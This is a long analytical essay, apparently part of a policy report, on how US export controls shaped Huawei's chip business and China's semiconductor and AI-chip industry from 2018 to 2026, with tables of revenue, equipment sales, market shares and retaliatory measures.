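Phones use far more advanced chips than network equipment does, so Huawei gave up most of its phone business to save the rest of the company. In November 2020 it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of dealers and a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. It later sold its Intel-based server business. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019, but at the start of 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million that year.

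The table gives figures from Huawei's annual reports, up to the one that Huawei (2026) published in March.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | R&D spending (billion yuan) | R&D as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | 101.5 | 14.1% |
| 2019 | 858.8 | 131.7 | 15.3% |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 141.9 | 15.9% |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 142.7 | 22.4% |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 161.5 | 25.1% |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 164.7 | 23.4% |
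| 2024 | 862.1 | 179.7 | 20.8% |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 192.3 | 21.8% |

Huawei's revenue grew by 19 per cent in 2019 despite the listing. It did not fall until 2021, after the United States had extended the rules to foreign factories. Revenue dropped by more than a quarter that year, partly because Huawei had sold Honor. The controls hurt Huawei much more once they covered TSMC than when they covered only American goods.

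The last column can mislead in a way that Hayakawa and Yang warned about. Research jumped from 16 to 22 per cent of revenue in 2021 because revenue fell, while the amount Huawei spent on research barely changed. Spending has risen since then, but its growth has been slower since the listing, at a little under 10 per cent a year from 2018 to 2025 compared with about 15 per cent a year from 2016 to 2018. A company this large might have slowed anyway, so this comparison gives only a crude estimate of R₀. Still, the totals give no sign that the controls made Huawei do more research than it otherwise would have, although they did change what its engineers worked on.

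### Rebuilding the parts

After the listing, Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei phones, which made them hard to sell outside China. Huawei introduced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019, and version 5, released in 2024, dropped support for Android apps. TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI, HarmonyOS and auto momentum in annual report* (2026) reports that more than 36 million devices ran version 5 or 6 by the end of 2025, and that over 10 million developers had registered. That is a respectable number of devices for a new system, but Huawei used to sell that many phones in about two months.

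Huawei's progress in replacing foreign components is harder to check. Ren Zhengfei, the company's founder, said in early 2023 that it had replaced more than 13,000 parts with Chinese ones and redesigned more than 4,000 circuit boards in three years. Outsiders could not verify his figures, and he had an interest in persuading Washington that the controls had failed.

In August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre chip made by SMIC. CSIS judged HiSilicon's design for the chip at least equal to the best Western designs of the 7-nanometre era, so HiSilicon's engineers had evidently not lost their skill. The phone was celebrated as a comeback, but its chip was a step behind the 5-nanometre one that TSMC had made for Huawei's flagship phone of 2020.

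The phone also depended heavily on foreign technology. CSIS's sources thought China's toolmakers together could supply less than a tenth of the types of advanced machine a 7-nanometre factory needs. They thought Huawei had most likely designed the chip with pirated American software. The memory came from SK Hynix of South Korea, which said it had stopped doing business with Huawei.

SMIC bought many of its machines legally. When American officials added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, they applied a presumption of denial only to licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Chipmakers can use up to 90 per cent of the same equipment for that generation and the one before, so very few machines met the test. Applicants pointed this out, and officials often approved the sales.

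Huawei's Ascend AI chips also predate the listing. The company announced the first ones in October 2018, when they had little chance against Nvidia. Nvidia had 90 per cent of China's AI computing market before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. American officials then barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, and many of its customers needed another supplier. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

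Huawei has also expanded in businesses where it had been small. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025* reports that sales of its car technology rose 72 per cent in 2025, to 45 billion yuan. The company now earns about 70 per cent of its revenue in China, up from just over half in 2018.

Huawei's plans for AI chips keep getting more ambitious. It plans to launch its next generation in 2027, with the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The version for training models will come three quarters earlier than planned, and Huawei has admitted that it cannot meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Because each chip is weak, Huawei links many of them together, and it has shipped more than 1,000 of these linked systems to over 370 customers.

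### The case that the controls still hold Huawei down

Chris McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Huawei's position is evidence that the controls work. His *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and finds that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and will be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei cannot make enough chips to make up the difference.

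The research group Epoch AI reaches much the same conclusion. Huawei's strongest chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s. That is under 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, which will equal 23 million H100s.

Even that output relies on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the 2026 chips use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in afterwards, and that the stockpile should run out this year. Half use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. Only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Many earlier Ascend chips contained silicon that Huawei had tricked TSMC into making by ordering through shell companies. The Cipher Brief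 cites testimony to Congress that TSMC made about two million pieces this way, while McGuire puts the number at nearly three million.

Memory is the tightest limit on Ascend production because SMIC probably has factory capacity to spare. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of them. The shortage has pushed up prices, with Huawei recently charging 60 per cent more for the Ascend 950DT, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans after Washington tightened its rules again in November 2026.

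This is strong evidence that controls cap Huawei's output, but the evidence is much stronger for some controls than for others. The memory shortage comes from the December 2024 rules. SMIC is stuck at around 7 nanometres largely because the Dutch government, at Washington's urging, never let ASML ship China an extreme ultraviolet machine. CSIS's sources said that ASML had been ready to ship one, which makes this one of the few cases where R₀ is fairly clear. Both measures apply to the whole of China, so they would limit Huawei almost as much if it had never been on the Entity List.

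The comparison with Nvidia is also more useful for answering a commercial question than Schelling's military one. An army that wanted the equivalent of 20,000 H100s for its own models would need about 2 per cent of Huawei's annual AI chip output, and would presumably get priority.

### The case that the controls created a rival

Before 2019 Huawei had little reason to help Chinese factories or toolmakers improve, because it could buy from TSMC and American companies. Now it has a strong reason to help them. CSIS reports that in March 2023 the government put Huawei, SMIC and two equipment makers, AMEC and Naura, at the centre of a new drive for self-reliance, with Huawei as the effective leader. In February 2025 Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told Xi Jinping, China's leader, that Huawei was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China's chip supply chain over 70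 per cent self-sufficient by 2028.

Martijn Rasser, an analyst at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the date was "not credible" for the most advanced chips. Like the Soviet collectors, Ren had a reason to exaggerate. But there is other evidence for the network, which is Park's model on a much larger scale. SemiAnalysis describes Huawei building its own factories, some of which the controls do not cover, and working with SMIC on manufacturing processes. The Ascend 950 is the first Huawei AI chip to use memory that Huawei designed itself.

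Customers can also help Huawei improve its software. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. It now plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei can fix the faults that such customers find, as in Clayton and colleagues' model. Epoch AI thinks this process has barely started. Chinese developers still train their best models mainly on Nvidia chips, and Huawei counts only 5,270 active developers a month for its AI chips.

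Demand for Ascend chips also depends on Beijing. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, but Beijing reportedly discouraged state-linked companies from buying it. McGuire read Beijing's earlier refusal of the much weaker H20 as a bargaining tactic. That may be right, but before the controls Beijing had let Nvidia supply nine-tenths of the market. Unless Beijing would have changed course anyway, steering buyers towards Huawei is a response to denial, and a clearer one than Huawei's research spending.

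Both sides of this argument could accept nearly all the same facts, including that Huawei cannot make enough chips and has organised many companies to help it make more. They disagree about when that effort will outweigh the shortage. Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, to produce the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory makers, this rises to between 12 and 18 million in 2030. Huawei would still be far behind Nvidia, but its output would have grown more than tenfold in two years.

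So far, there is much better evidence that the controls have limited Huawei than that they have created a rival. Judging by Huawei's record, they denied China a large amount of computing power up to 2026. Whether they will have been worth it over fifteen years depends on factories that have not been built yet.

### Huawei's decisions and the state's money

Huawei survived 2021 mostly through its own decisions. It bought chips while it could, sold the businesses that used most of them and kept its research budget level while revenue fell sharply. Its employees own it through a scheme run by its trade union, so no outside shareholders could demand cuts. Direct government grants came to only about 6.5 billion yuan in 2022, or 4 per cent of that year's R&D spending.

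The Chinese state has helped rebuild the supply chain. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, estimated that Huawei was receiving $30 billion in state support to build chip factories, more than it had spent on research in any year up to then. The association has an interest in stressing Chinese subsidies. The state also backs SMIC and the memory makers. Some of its help, such as pressing buyers to choose Chinese chips, is hard to value in money.

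This division fits Kooi's theory fairly well. After what happened to ZTE, nobody at Huawei could doubt that the company's survival was at stake, but most of the benefits of a national chip equipment industry go to others. Without the state, Huawei would probably still be a large maker of network equipment and car electronics, but it is hard to see how it could have become the centre of a chip industry.

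### How far Huawei's experience carries over

Huawei is a very unusual target. In 2018 it had one of the two best phone-chip design teams in the world and over 100 billion yuan a year to spend on research. ZTE, which made similar equipment but had no comparable chip arm, stopped work within a month of losing access to US technology. Albertson and colleagues found that listed companies lose more than half their revenue on average, whereas Huawei's revenue in 2025 was 22 per cent above its 2018 level, before adjusting for inflation. Anyone who expects a typical listed company to respond as Huawei did will greatly overestimate how much controls spur indigenization.

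One company's history can show which responses to controls are possible and in what order they happen. Huawei's shows that a target with warning can stockpile, that a control which leaves foreign factories free to supply the target can push it towards its own designs, and that good designers can keep working after losing access to good factories. It cannot show how often these responses happen, and there is no comparable unlisted company against which to measure the effect of the controls.

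Huawei is close to a best case among Chinese chip designers. If the Chinese company with the best designers and the most government help produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, a smaller Chinese designer is unlikely to do better on its own. But Huawei's output is a poor measure of China's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of the high-bandwidth memory from CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and other designers compete for it. Some of the capacity that Huawei's orders help to pay for will be used for other companies' chips.

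## Industry data: China's semiconductor investment before and after the controls

Huawei rebuilt its supply chain with factories, toolmakers and memory companies that Beijing had been funding for years. Industry-wide figures can show whether that funding, or companies' response to it, changed after Huawei's listing in May 2019 or the chip controls of October 2022. We can't observe China without the controls, so the nearest substitute for R₀ is what Beijing had already planned. It is a poor substitute because Chinese industrial plans often miss their targets.

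### What Beijing planned before the controls

Self-sufficiency in chips was already a goal of China's 2006 science and technology plan, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 paper by Gregory Allen. The government backed that goal with substantial funding through the Big Fund in 2014, and in 2015 it announced Made in China 2025, a programme to replace imports in ten industries. That September, two and a half years before the ZTE ban, a technical roadmap set deadlines for chipmaking tools.

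The table compares the main goals with the results. Some of the figures come from CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a 2026 paper by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, who, unlike Allen, think the controls sped up China's localization.

| Goal | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese suppliers meet 70% of domestic chip demand | 2025 | About 30% |
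| Chinese firms supply half of the tools for 90–32 nm chips | 2020 | Almost certainly missed: they had 10–15% of the whole tool market |
| Chinese firms supply 30% of the tools for 20–14 nm chips | 2025 | Unclear: they had up to 35% of the whole tool market |
| Chinese immersion lithography machines | 2025 | Announced, but factories still rely on ASML |
| Chinese extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | 2030 | A prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory |

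Shivakumar and colleagues say that the 35 per cent share beat the official target of 30 per cent. But Allen lists that target as covering only tools for 20–14 nanometre chips, and Shivakumar and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that the gains probably came from tools for older chips.

The Chinese government already wanted nearly all of this in 2015, so the controls can't have created the ambition. But because it missed most of its deadlines, its targets are a poor guide to what Chinese firms would have achieved without the controls.

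### The supercomputers of 2015

The United States had already tried withholding advanced processors on a small scale. Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that ran on Intel chips, became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2013. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department added the military university that built it and the Guangzhou centre that housed it to the Entity List, citing work related to nuclear explosives. It then refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade.

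In June 2016, fourteen months after the United States refused to license Intel chips for an upgrade to the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2, used processors designed in China, and led the world ranking for two years. China would almost certainly have built it without the refusal, although people still cite it as proof that the refusal backfired. Fourteen months is too short to design a new processor, make 40,000 of them and build the world's fastest computer, and an earlier Sunway supercomputer had already run on Chinese processors in 2011.

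The upgrade of Tianhe-2 is better evidence. Its builders replaced the missing Intel parts with their own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. They had hoped to reach a peak of about 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) in 2015 or 2016, but reached it in about 2018. The refusal therefore delayed them by two or three years, and left China with a working accelerator that it would have had much less reason to finish if Intel had delivered.

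Supercomputers are an easy case for the targeted state, though. One machine needs tens of thousands of chips, while the AI industry needs millions, and the buyer is a state laboratory that can tolerate high costs and awkward software.

### Three funds

The first phase of the Big Fund, in 2014, raised about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion). The second, registered in October 2019, had 204 billion yuan ($29 billion). The third, in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan ($47 billion), slightly more than the first two combined.

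The size of the second fund fits a plan that existed before Huawei's listing, although the fund looks like a response because it came five months after the listing, in 2019. Bloomberg had reported in March 2018, a month before the ZTE ban, that the fund's managers were trying to raise between 150 and 200 billion yuan, and they ended up with almost exactly the top of that range.

The third fund is larger than the trend would suggest. The second was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the same growth would have made the third about 300 billion yuan. A crude estimate is therefore that the controls provoked the other 44 billion, or an eighth of the total. This could easily be wrong in either direction, but there are two reasons it may be too low. Fear of controls may have enlarged the second fund too, which would make the trend too steep. And a corruption investigation had reached the fund's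 top managers in 2022, so without the controls Beijing might have been in less of a hurry to trust it with more money.

The funds are only part of the public money. Shivakumar and colleagues cite an estimate of $150 billion since 2014, while Allen, who includes tax credits and other subsidies, puts the total in the hundreds of billions. Much of this money came before the October 2022 controls. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone.

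The purpose of the investment did change. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025), the government used to concentrate on factories because it assumed that Western technology would remain available, and has since put far more into chip research. Plans from before 2018 already aimed to develop Chinese tools, but they didn't assume that China would have to reinvent the whole supply chain.

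### Equipment, output and imports

Three official or industry series cover the periods before and after the controls. SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, tracks sales of chipmaking tools in China, including sales to foreign-owned factories. China's statistics bureau counts the chips made in the country, and the customs service records the value of chip imports.

| Year | Equipment sales ($bn) | Chips made (bn) | Chip imports ($bn) |
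|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 13.1 | 174 | 312 |
| 2019 | 13.5 | 202 | 306 |
| 2020 | 18.7 | 261 | 350 |
| 2021 | 29.6 | 359 | 433 |
| 2022 | 28.3 | 324 | 416 |
| 2023 | 36.6 | 351 | 349 |
| 2024 | 49.6 | 451 | 386 |

Equipment sales were $4.9 billion in 2015. They grew by about 39 per cent a year up to 2018, 31 per cent a year from then to 2021, and 19 per cent a year from 2021 to 2024. The dollar amounts kept rising, but the growth rates don't suggest a surge that began in 2019. The jump in 2020 and 2021 also coincided with a worldwide chip shortage, when factories everywhere were buying equipment.

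The trend in equipment sales changed after October 2022. Between 2022 and 2024, sales rose by 75 per cent in China and fell by about 15 per cent in the rest of the world, raising China's share of the world market from roughly a quarter to more than two-fifths.

Most of that money went to foreign toolmakers. Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, and thinks Chinese factories were buying early because they expected further controls. The US government had encouraged this by saying it would update its rules every year. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, told investors that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they had yet to "digest" what they already had. *As US chip restrictions widen, China balances export success & import dependency* (Chen, 2026) adds that the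 Dutch share of China's equipment imports more than doubled after 2023. So the first large response to the controls, at least for a while, was a rush to buy foreign machines rather than indigenization.

Other changes in the table are less informative than they look. Shivakumar and colleagues point out that chip output fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022 after the controls. But the controls only arrived in October, and Chinese factories were also dealing with lockdowns and a worldwide slump in demand for electronics. Imports fell by 19 per cent between 2021 and 2023, partly because memory chips had become much cheaper.

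Chen finds that China's chip output has almost quadrupled in ten years, while its chip imports and exports have risen roughly together. China is still far from replacing its foreign suppliers, though some of them now depend less on the Chinese market. The share of South Korea's chip exports going to China fell from more than 70 per cent in 2018 to 53 per cent at the end of 2024.

### Who makes the tools

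The best evidence that the controls sped China up is Chinese firms' growing share of the country's chipmaking tool market. Shivakumar and colleagues put that share at 10 to 15 per cent before the controls, despite years of subsidy, and say it rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025. It reached 40 per cent in etching and in depositing thin films, two of the main steps in making a chip. Naura supplies 60 per cent of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines.

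These figures are inconsistent with earlier ones. Allen's CSIS paper gives a share of 9.6 per cent for 2023 and cites another estimate of 15 per cent. Applying the old and new shares to the equipment sales above implies that Chinese toolmakers sold between $3.5 billion and $5.5 billion in 2023 and more than $12 billion in 2024. Their sales did not grow that fast. Naura's revenue grew by about 35 per cent in 2024 and AMEC's by about 45 per cent, so part of the jump must come from differences in what the estimates count.

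Stockpiling also distorts the Chinese share of equipment purchases. Suppose Chinese factories buy 85 units of foreign equipment and 15 of Chinese equipment in one year, a Chinese share of 15 per cent. If they have stockpiled enough to buy only 45 foreign units the next year, the Chinese share rises to 25 per cent even though sales of Chinese equipment have not grown. The rush for foreign tools probably lowered the share until 2024 and raised it afterwards.

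A real increase is still likely. Chinese factories used to avoid local tools because a bad machine can ruin chips worth far more than the money saved by buying it. American toolmakers told CSIS that their Chinese customers were designing out their equipment, and that their sales were growing much more slowly than they otherwise would have. Some customers now insist that toolmakers ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

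Chinese demand for American companies' chipmaking tools also hurts the United States when the companies meet it from plants abroad. In 2016 the three largest American toolmakers sold about as much equipment to China as the United States exported there. By 2024 they sold about three times as much as the United States exported, because they were supplying China from plants in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Allen attributes much of the shift to early controls that covered only goods shipped from the United States.

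R&D spending followed a different pattern from market share. Allen added up R&D spending at the eight largest Chinese toolmakers that publish accounts and found that it grew very fast both before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. The 2022 rules may have slowed growth by cutting these companies off from American components and advice, or stockpiling of foreign tools may have reduced their sales. Either way, the industry was not short of research money before the controls could have provoked Beijing into spending more. The figures leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which publish no accounts and may be where much of the new effort went.

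### Mature chips and advanced chips

China is winning in mature chips, the older kinds used in cars, appliances and industrial machines. Shivakumar and colleagues report that its capacity to make them grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025 and is now about half of the world total. Its share of sales is smaller, around 30 per cent according to Aaj TV's *China narrows gap in global chip race despite US export curbs* (2026). The controls mostly leave these chips alone, and American policy has long allowed China to buy the tools to make them. In ordinary working memory (DRAM), the Chinese firm CXMT went from almost nothing to 5 per cent of the world market in five years.

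Beijing planned to expand mature-chip production before 2018, but the controls may have made the expansion larger. Allen argues that they left total investment about the same but changed its direction. Chinese firms that could no longer compete to make the most advanced chips invested in dominating the market for mature ones. Foreign firms then stayed away from mature chips for fear of a glut, which left more of the market to China.

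China's advanced chips are still limited to about 7 nanometres for physical reasons. Without extreme ultraviolet light, a factory has to print the finest patterns in several passes, and every additional step can spoil some of the chips. If each of ten extra steps ruins 5 per cent of the remaining chips, only about 60 per cent survive. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 40 per cent of Huawei's AI chips were usable, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. At that rate, a wafer with room for 80 chips yields 32 usable ones, and the cost of the whole wafer is spread over those 32.

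High-bandwidth memory is harder to make than ordinary memory because the manufacturer has to stack eight or more thin chips and connect them with thousands of vertical wires, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. CXMT has succeeded with ordinary memory but has not yet had the same success with high-bandwidth memory.

China is furthest behind in lithography. Former ASML engineers built the Shenzhen prototype using parts from old ASML machines. When Reuters described it in December 2025, it could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. Analysts cited by Aaj TV think China may need a decade or more to catch up in advanced chips, while officials in Zhejiang province want local firms to design and make 7 to 3 nanometre chips within five years. The analysts' estimate is more reliable, given how the 2015 deadlines turned out.

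Allen also finds that controls set some Chinese firms back. Makers of storage chips and designers of phone processors were catching up with the world's leaders before 2020 and fell further behind afterwards. Nothing in the plans of 2014 or 2015 would explain this reversal.

### Who supplies the AI chips

The market for AI chips has changed more than any other, and much of the change was recent.

| Source of the estimate | Period | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share |
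|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive | Before the controls | About 95% | Not given |
| Bernstein, a research firm | 2025 | About 40% | About 40% |
| IDC, a market research firm | January–June 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein's forecast | All of 2026 | About 8% | About 50% |

Huang's and Bernstein's figures appear in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), and IDC's in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in the first half of 2026, about 530,000 fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000, so it replaced about half of what Nvidia lost. Four smaller Chinese suppliers, led by Alibaba's chip arm T-Head, together had another 19 per cent of the market. Forecasts of the eventual Chinese share range from about half to 90 per cent, the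 figure in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

Nvidia's 34 per cent share is hard to explain, because the company had almost no legal sales of AI chips to China in that half-year. Deliveries of its H200 processor began only in the summer. ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC didn't say which products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which American rules bar from China. If the total includes smuggled chips, Nvidia's share partly reflects evasion of the controls. Counting chips also overstates Huawei's position, since each of its chips is less powerful than Nvidia's best. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models.

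Even so, Chinese suppliers' share of this market has grown from about 5% to around half in four years. The 2015 roadmap contains nothing comparable, and firms with a free choice would not have switched so quickly from better chips to worse ones. American rules kept out the best Nvidia chips, and from 2025 Beijing's own rules caused much of the remaining shift.

### What happened when sales reopened

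In 2025 and 2026, Washington twice offered to let China buy chips that US controls had blocked. If the controls had pushed China to develop its own chips only by cutting off supply, Chinese buyers should have come back.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of the H20, the weaker of the two chips, in the quarter to April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence. Washington agreed in July to let sales resume, but within weeks China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the chip. Officials then pressed companies not to buy it. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth.

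American officials had given the Chinese government more reason to fear dependence. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July that the idea was to sell the Chinese enough to get their developers "addicted" to American technology.

The H200 was a far more generous offer. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best Nvidia chip under control had been 23.6 times as powerful as the best one China could freely buy, and that the new policy cut that ratio to 3.54. From January 2026, American officials reviewed applications case by case and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each could apparently buy up to 100,000 chips, or about a million in total.

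Very few H200s reached mainland China. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that in mid-July an American official described deliveries as very limited. In August, ByteDance and Tencent received some under Chinese import licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Hong Kong lacks the power supply to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, a tenth of what Washington allowed.

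On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the previous quarter, about 2 per cent of its $115.8 billion revenue. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason. Beijing's restrictions would be enough to explain the halt, but Huang had resigned the week before and Washington was scrutinising Nvidia's Chinese business, so the halt isn't clear evidence of what Beijing wanted.

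Chinese companies wanted to buy again, but the authorities stopped most of them. The companies were short of computing power throughout, and they would not have shipped 600,000 expensive chips to Hong Kong without expecting to use them. This is the gap between companies and the state that Kooi's theory describes. The import restrictions are what Clayton and colleagues' model predicts of a government that expects coercion.

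Beijing let in enough H200 chips to help its leading AI companies and kept the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. It seems to have been calibrating its imports, which makes McGuire's reading of the H20 refusal as a bargaining tactic less convincing for the H200. If Beijing had only been bargaining, it would have had little reason to keep up the restrictions for months while its own companies were short of chips.

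The test is seriously limited because Washington never offered dependable access. It capped the number of H200s, chose the buyers and charged a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the United States, and in the same year it tightened other chip rules. Chinese planners therefore had no more reason than before to expect steady supply in 2030. The episode is good evidence that a revocable offer does not undo indigenization once it has started, but the effect of a firm promise is unknown because none has been made.

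### Doing more with fewer chips

Foreign manufacturers responded to China's rare-earth limits by learning to use less of the metals, and Chinese AI developers have similarly learned to use less compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months, far less compute than American companies were thought to be using for models of similar quality. The H800 was a version of Nvidia's best chip with slower connections between chips, designed to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's engineers wrote unusually low-level code to work around the slow connections. They also divided the model into many specialised parts, so that it uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token.

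DeepSeek's achievement depended on American chips that were legal to export to China until October 2023. Efficient methods also don't remove the disadvantage of having fewer chips, since a rival with more can copy them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can run and adapt the models. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked at whether this is connected to the controls. They counted how often developers forked public code for language models (copied it in order to modify it). Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per Chinese project, or about one extra fork every seven weeks,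 and by 0.012 per American project. After 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards compressing models and running them at lower cost.

Jin and colleagues report an association and don't say that the controls caused it. Almost any change in AI after 2022 could also be a response to new AI releases. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and Meta released the first of its widely copied open models a few months later. Beijing's 2021 five-year plan had also already promoted open-source software.

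The controls may still have encouraged openness. A company without enough chips to serve users around the world can win them over by letting them run its model on their own machines. But releasing models openly would have suited companies trying to catch up with OpenAI even without the controls. The shift towards efficiency is easier to link to the controls, because a shortage of chips gives developers a direct reason to economise, though cheaper models sell better everywhere.

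### Did the controls speed China up?

Shivakumar and colleagues make the best case that the controls strengthened China's chip industry. In their account, Beijing had supplied money for years, but the industry lacked customers. Chinese companies preferred foreign chips and tools because they were better, and official pressure to buy domestic ones had disappointing results. The controls made it risky to rely on any foreign supplier, so Chinese toolmakers and chip designers got the large orders and the complaints from demanding users that they needed to improve. Shivakumar and colleagues think any advantage the United States gained may be short-lived.

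Allen doesn't dispute that the controls made Beijing and Chinese companies more determined, but he argues that more determination doesn't mean more capacity. He thinks that by 2022 Chinese toolmakers were already absorbing about as much money as they could use and were limited by know-how, which the controls made harder to get. He notes that China came to dominate solar cells and electric cars even though the United States imposed no controls on them. Tesla's Shanghai factory now buys over 95 per cent of its parts locally, and the suppliers it trained also sell to its rivals. Allen also argues that if the United States sold China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and go on building its own.

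The solar and car examples are strong evidence that access doesn't prevent indigenization, but weaker evidence that denial doesn't hasten it, since chips are harder to make and the state might have needed the extra push. The submarine comparison assumes its conclusion, because no government would rely on a rival for submarines, whereas Chinese companies willingly relied on American chips for decades.

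The two arguments also fit different parts of the industry. In lithography and advanced memory, China lacked know-how, and the controls have slowed it down. In mature tools, Chinese machines were nearly good enough but lacked buyers, and the controls probably sped China up. This complicates the case for narrow controls, because the United States was still willing to sell most tools of this kind, but Chinese factories replaced them for fear of further restrictions.

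Allen's claim that no change in U.S. policy would make Beijing abandon its drive for self-sufficiency is convincing for chipmaking tools, for which China already had official targets in 2015. It is less convincing for AI chips, which Beijing began turning away only after Washington showed it could cut off the supply.

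## The record of retaliation, 2018 to 2026

When Beijing kept out Nvidia's chips, it hurt Chinese companies as well as Nvidia. Beijing can retaliate against a control in other ways, such as restricting what Americans can buy from China or which American firms can do business there. Governments announce such measures on known dates, so retaliation is the easiest response to match with a possible cause. The table pairs the main American measures since 2018 with what China did next.

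| American measure | China's answer | Delay | Reason Beijing gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018: ban on supplying ZTE | No countermeasure; Xi appealed to Trump | None | None |
| July 2018: first tariffs | Equal tariffs | Same day | The tariffs |
| May 2019: Huawei on the Entity List | Plan for a list of "unreliable" foreign companies | Two weeks | Harm to Chinese companies |
| October 2022: chip and tool controls | Complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO); later a partial ban on Micron | Two months; seven months | Trade rules; network security |
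| First half of 2023: Japanese and Dutch tool controls, at US urging | Licences for gallium and germanium | Days after the Dutch rules | National security |
| October 2023: wider chip controls | Licences for graphite | Three days | National security |
| December 2024: more tools, memory and listed companies | Minerals ban | One day | National security |
| February 2025: 10% tariff | Tariffs and action against US companies | Three days | The tariff |
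| April 2025: worldwide tariffs | Tariffs, rare earth licences, company listings | Two days | The tariffs; national security |
| September 2025: affiliates rule | Wider rare earth controls | Nine days | National security |
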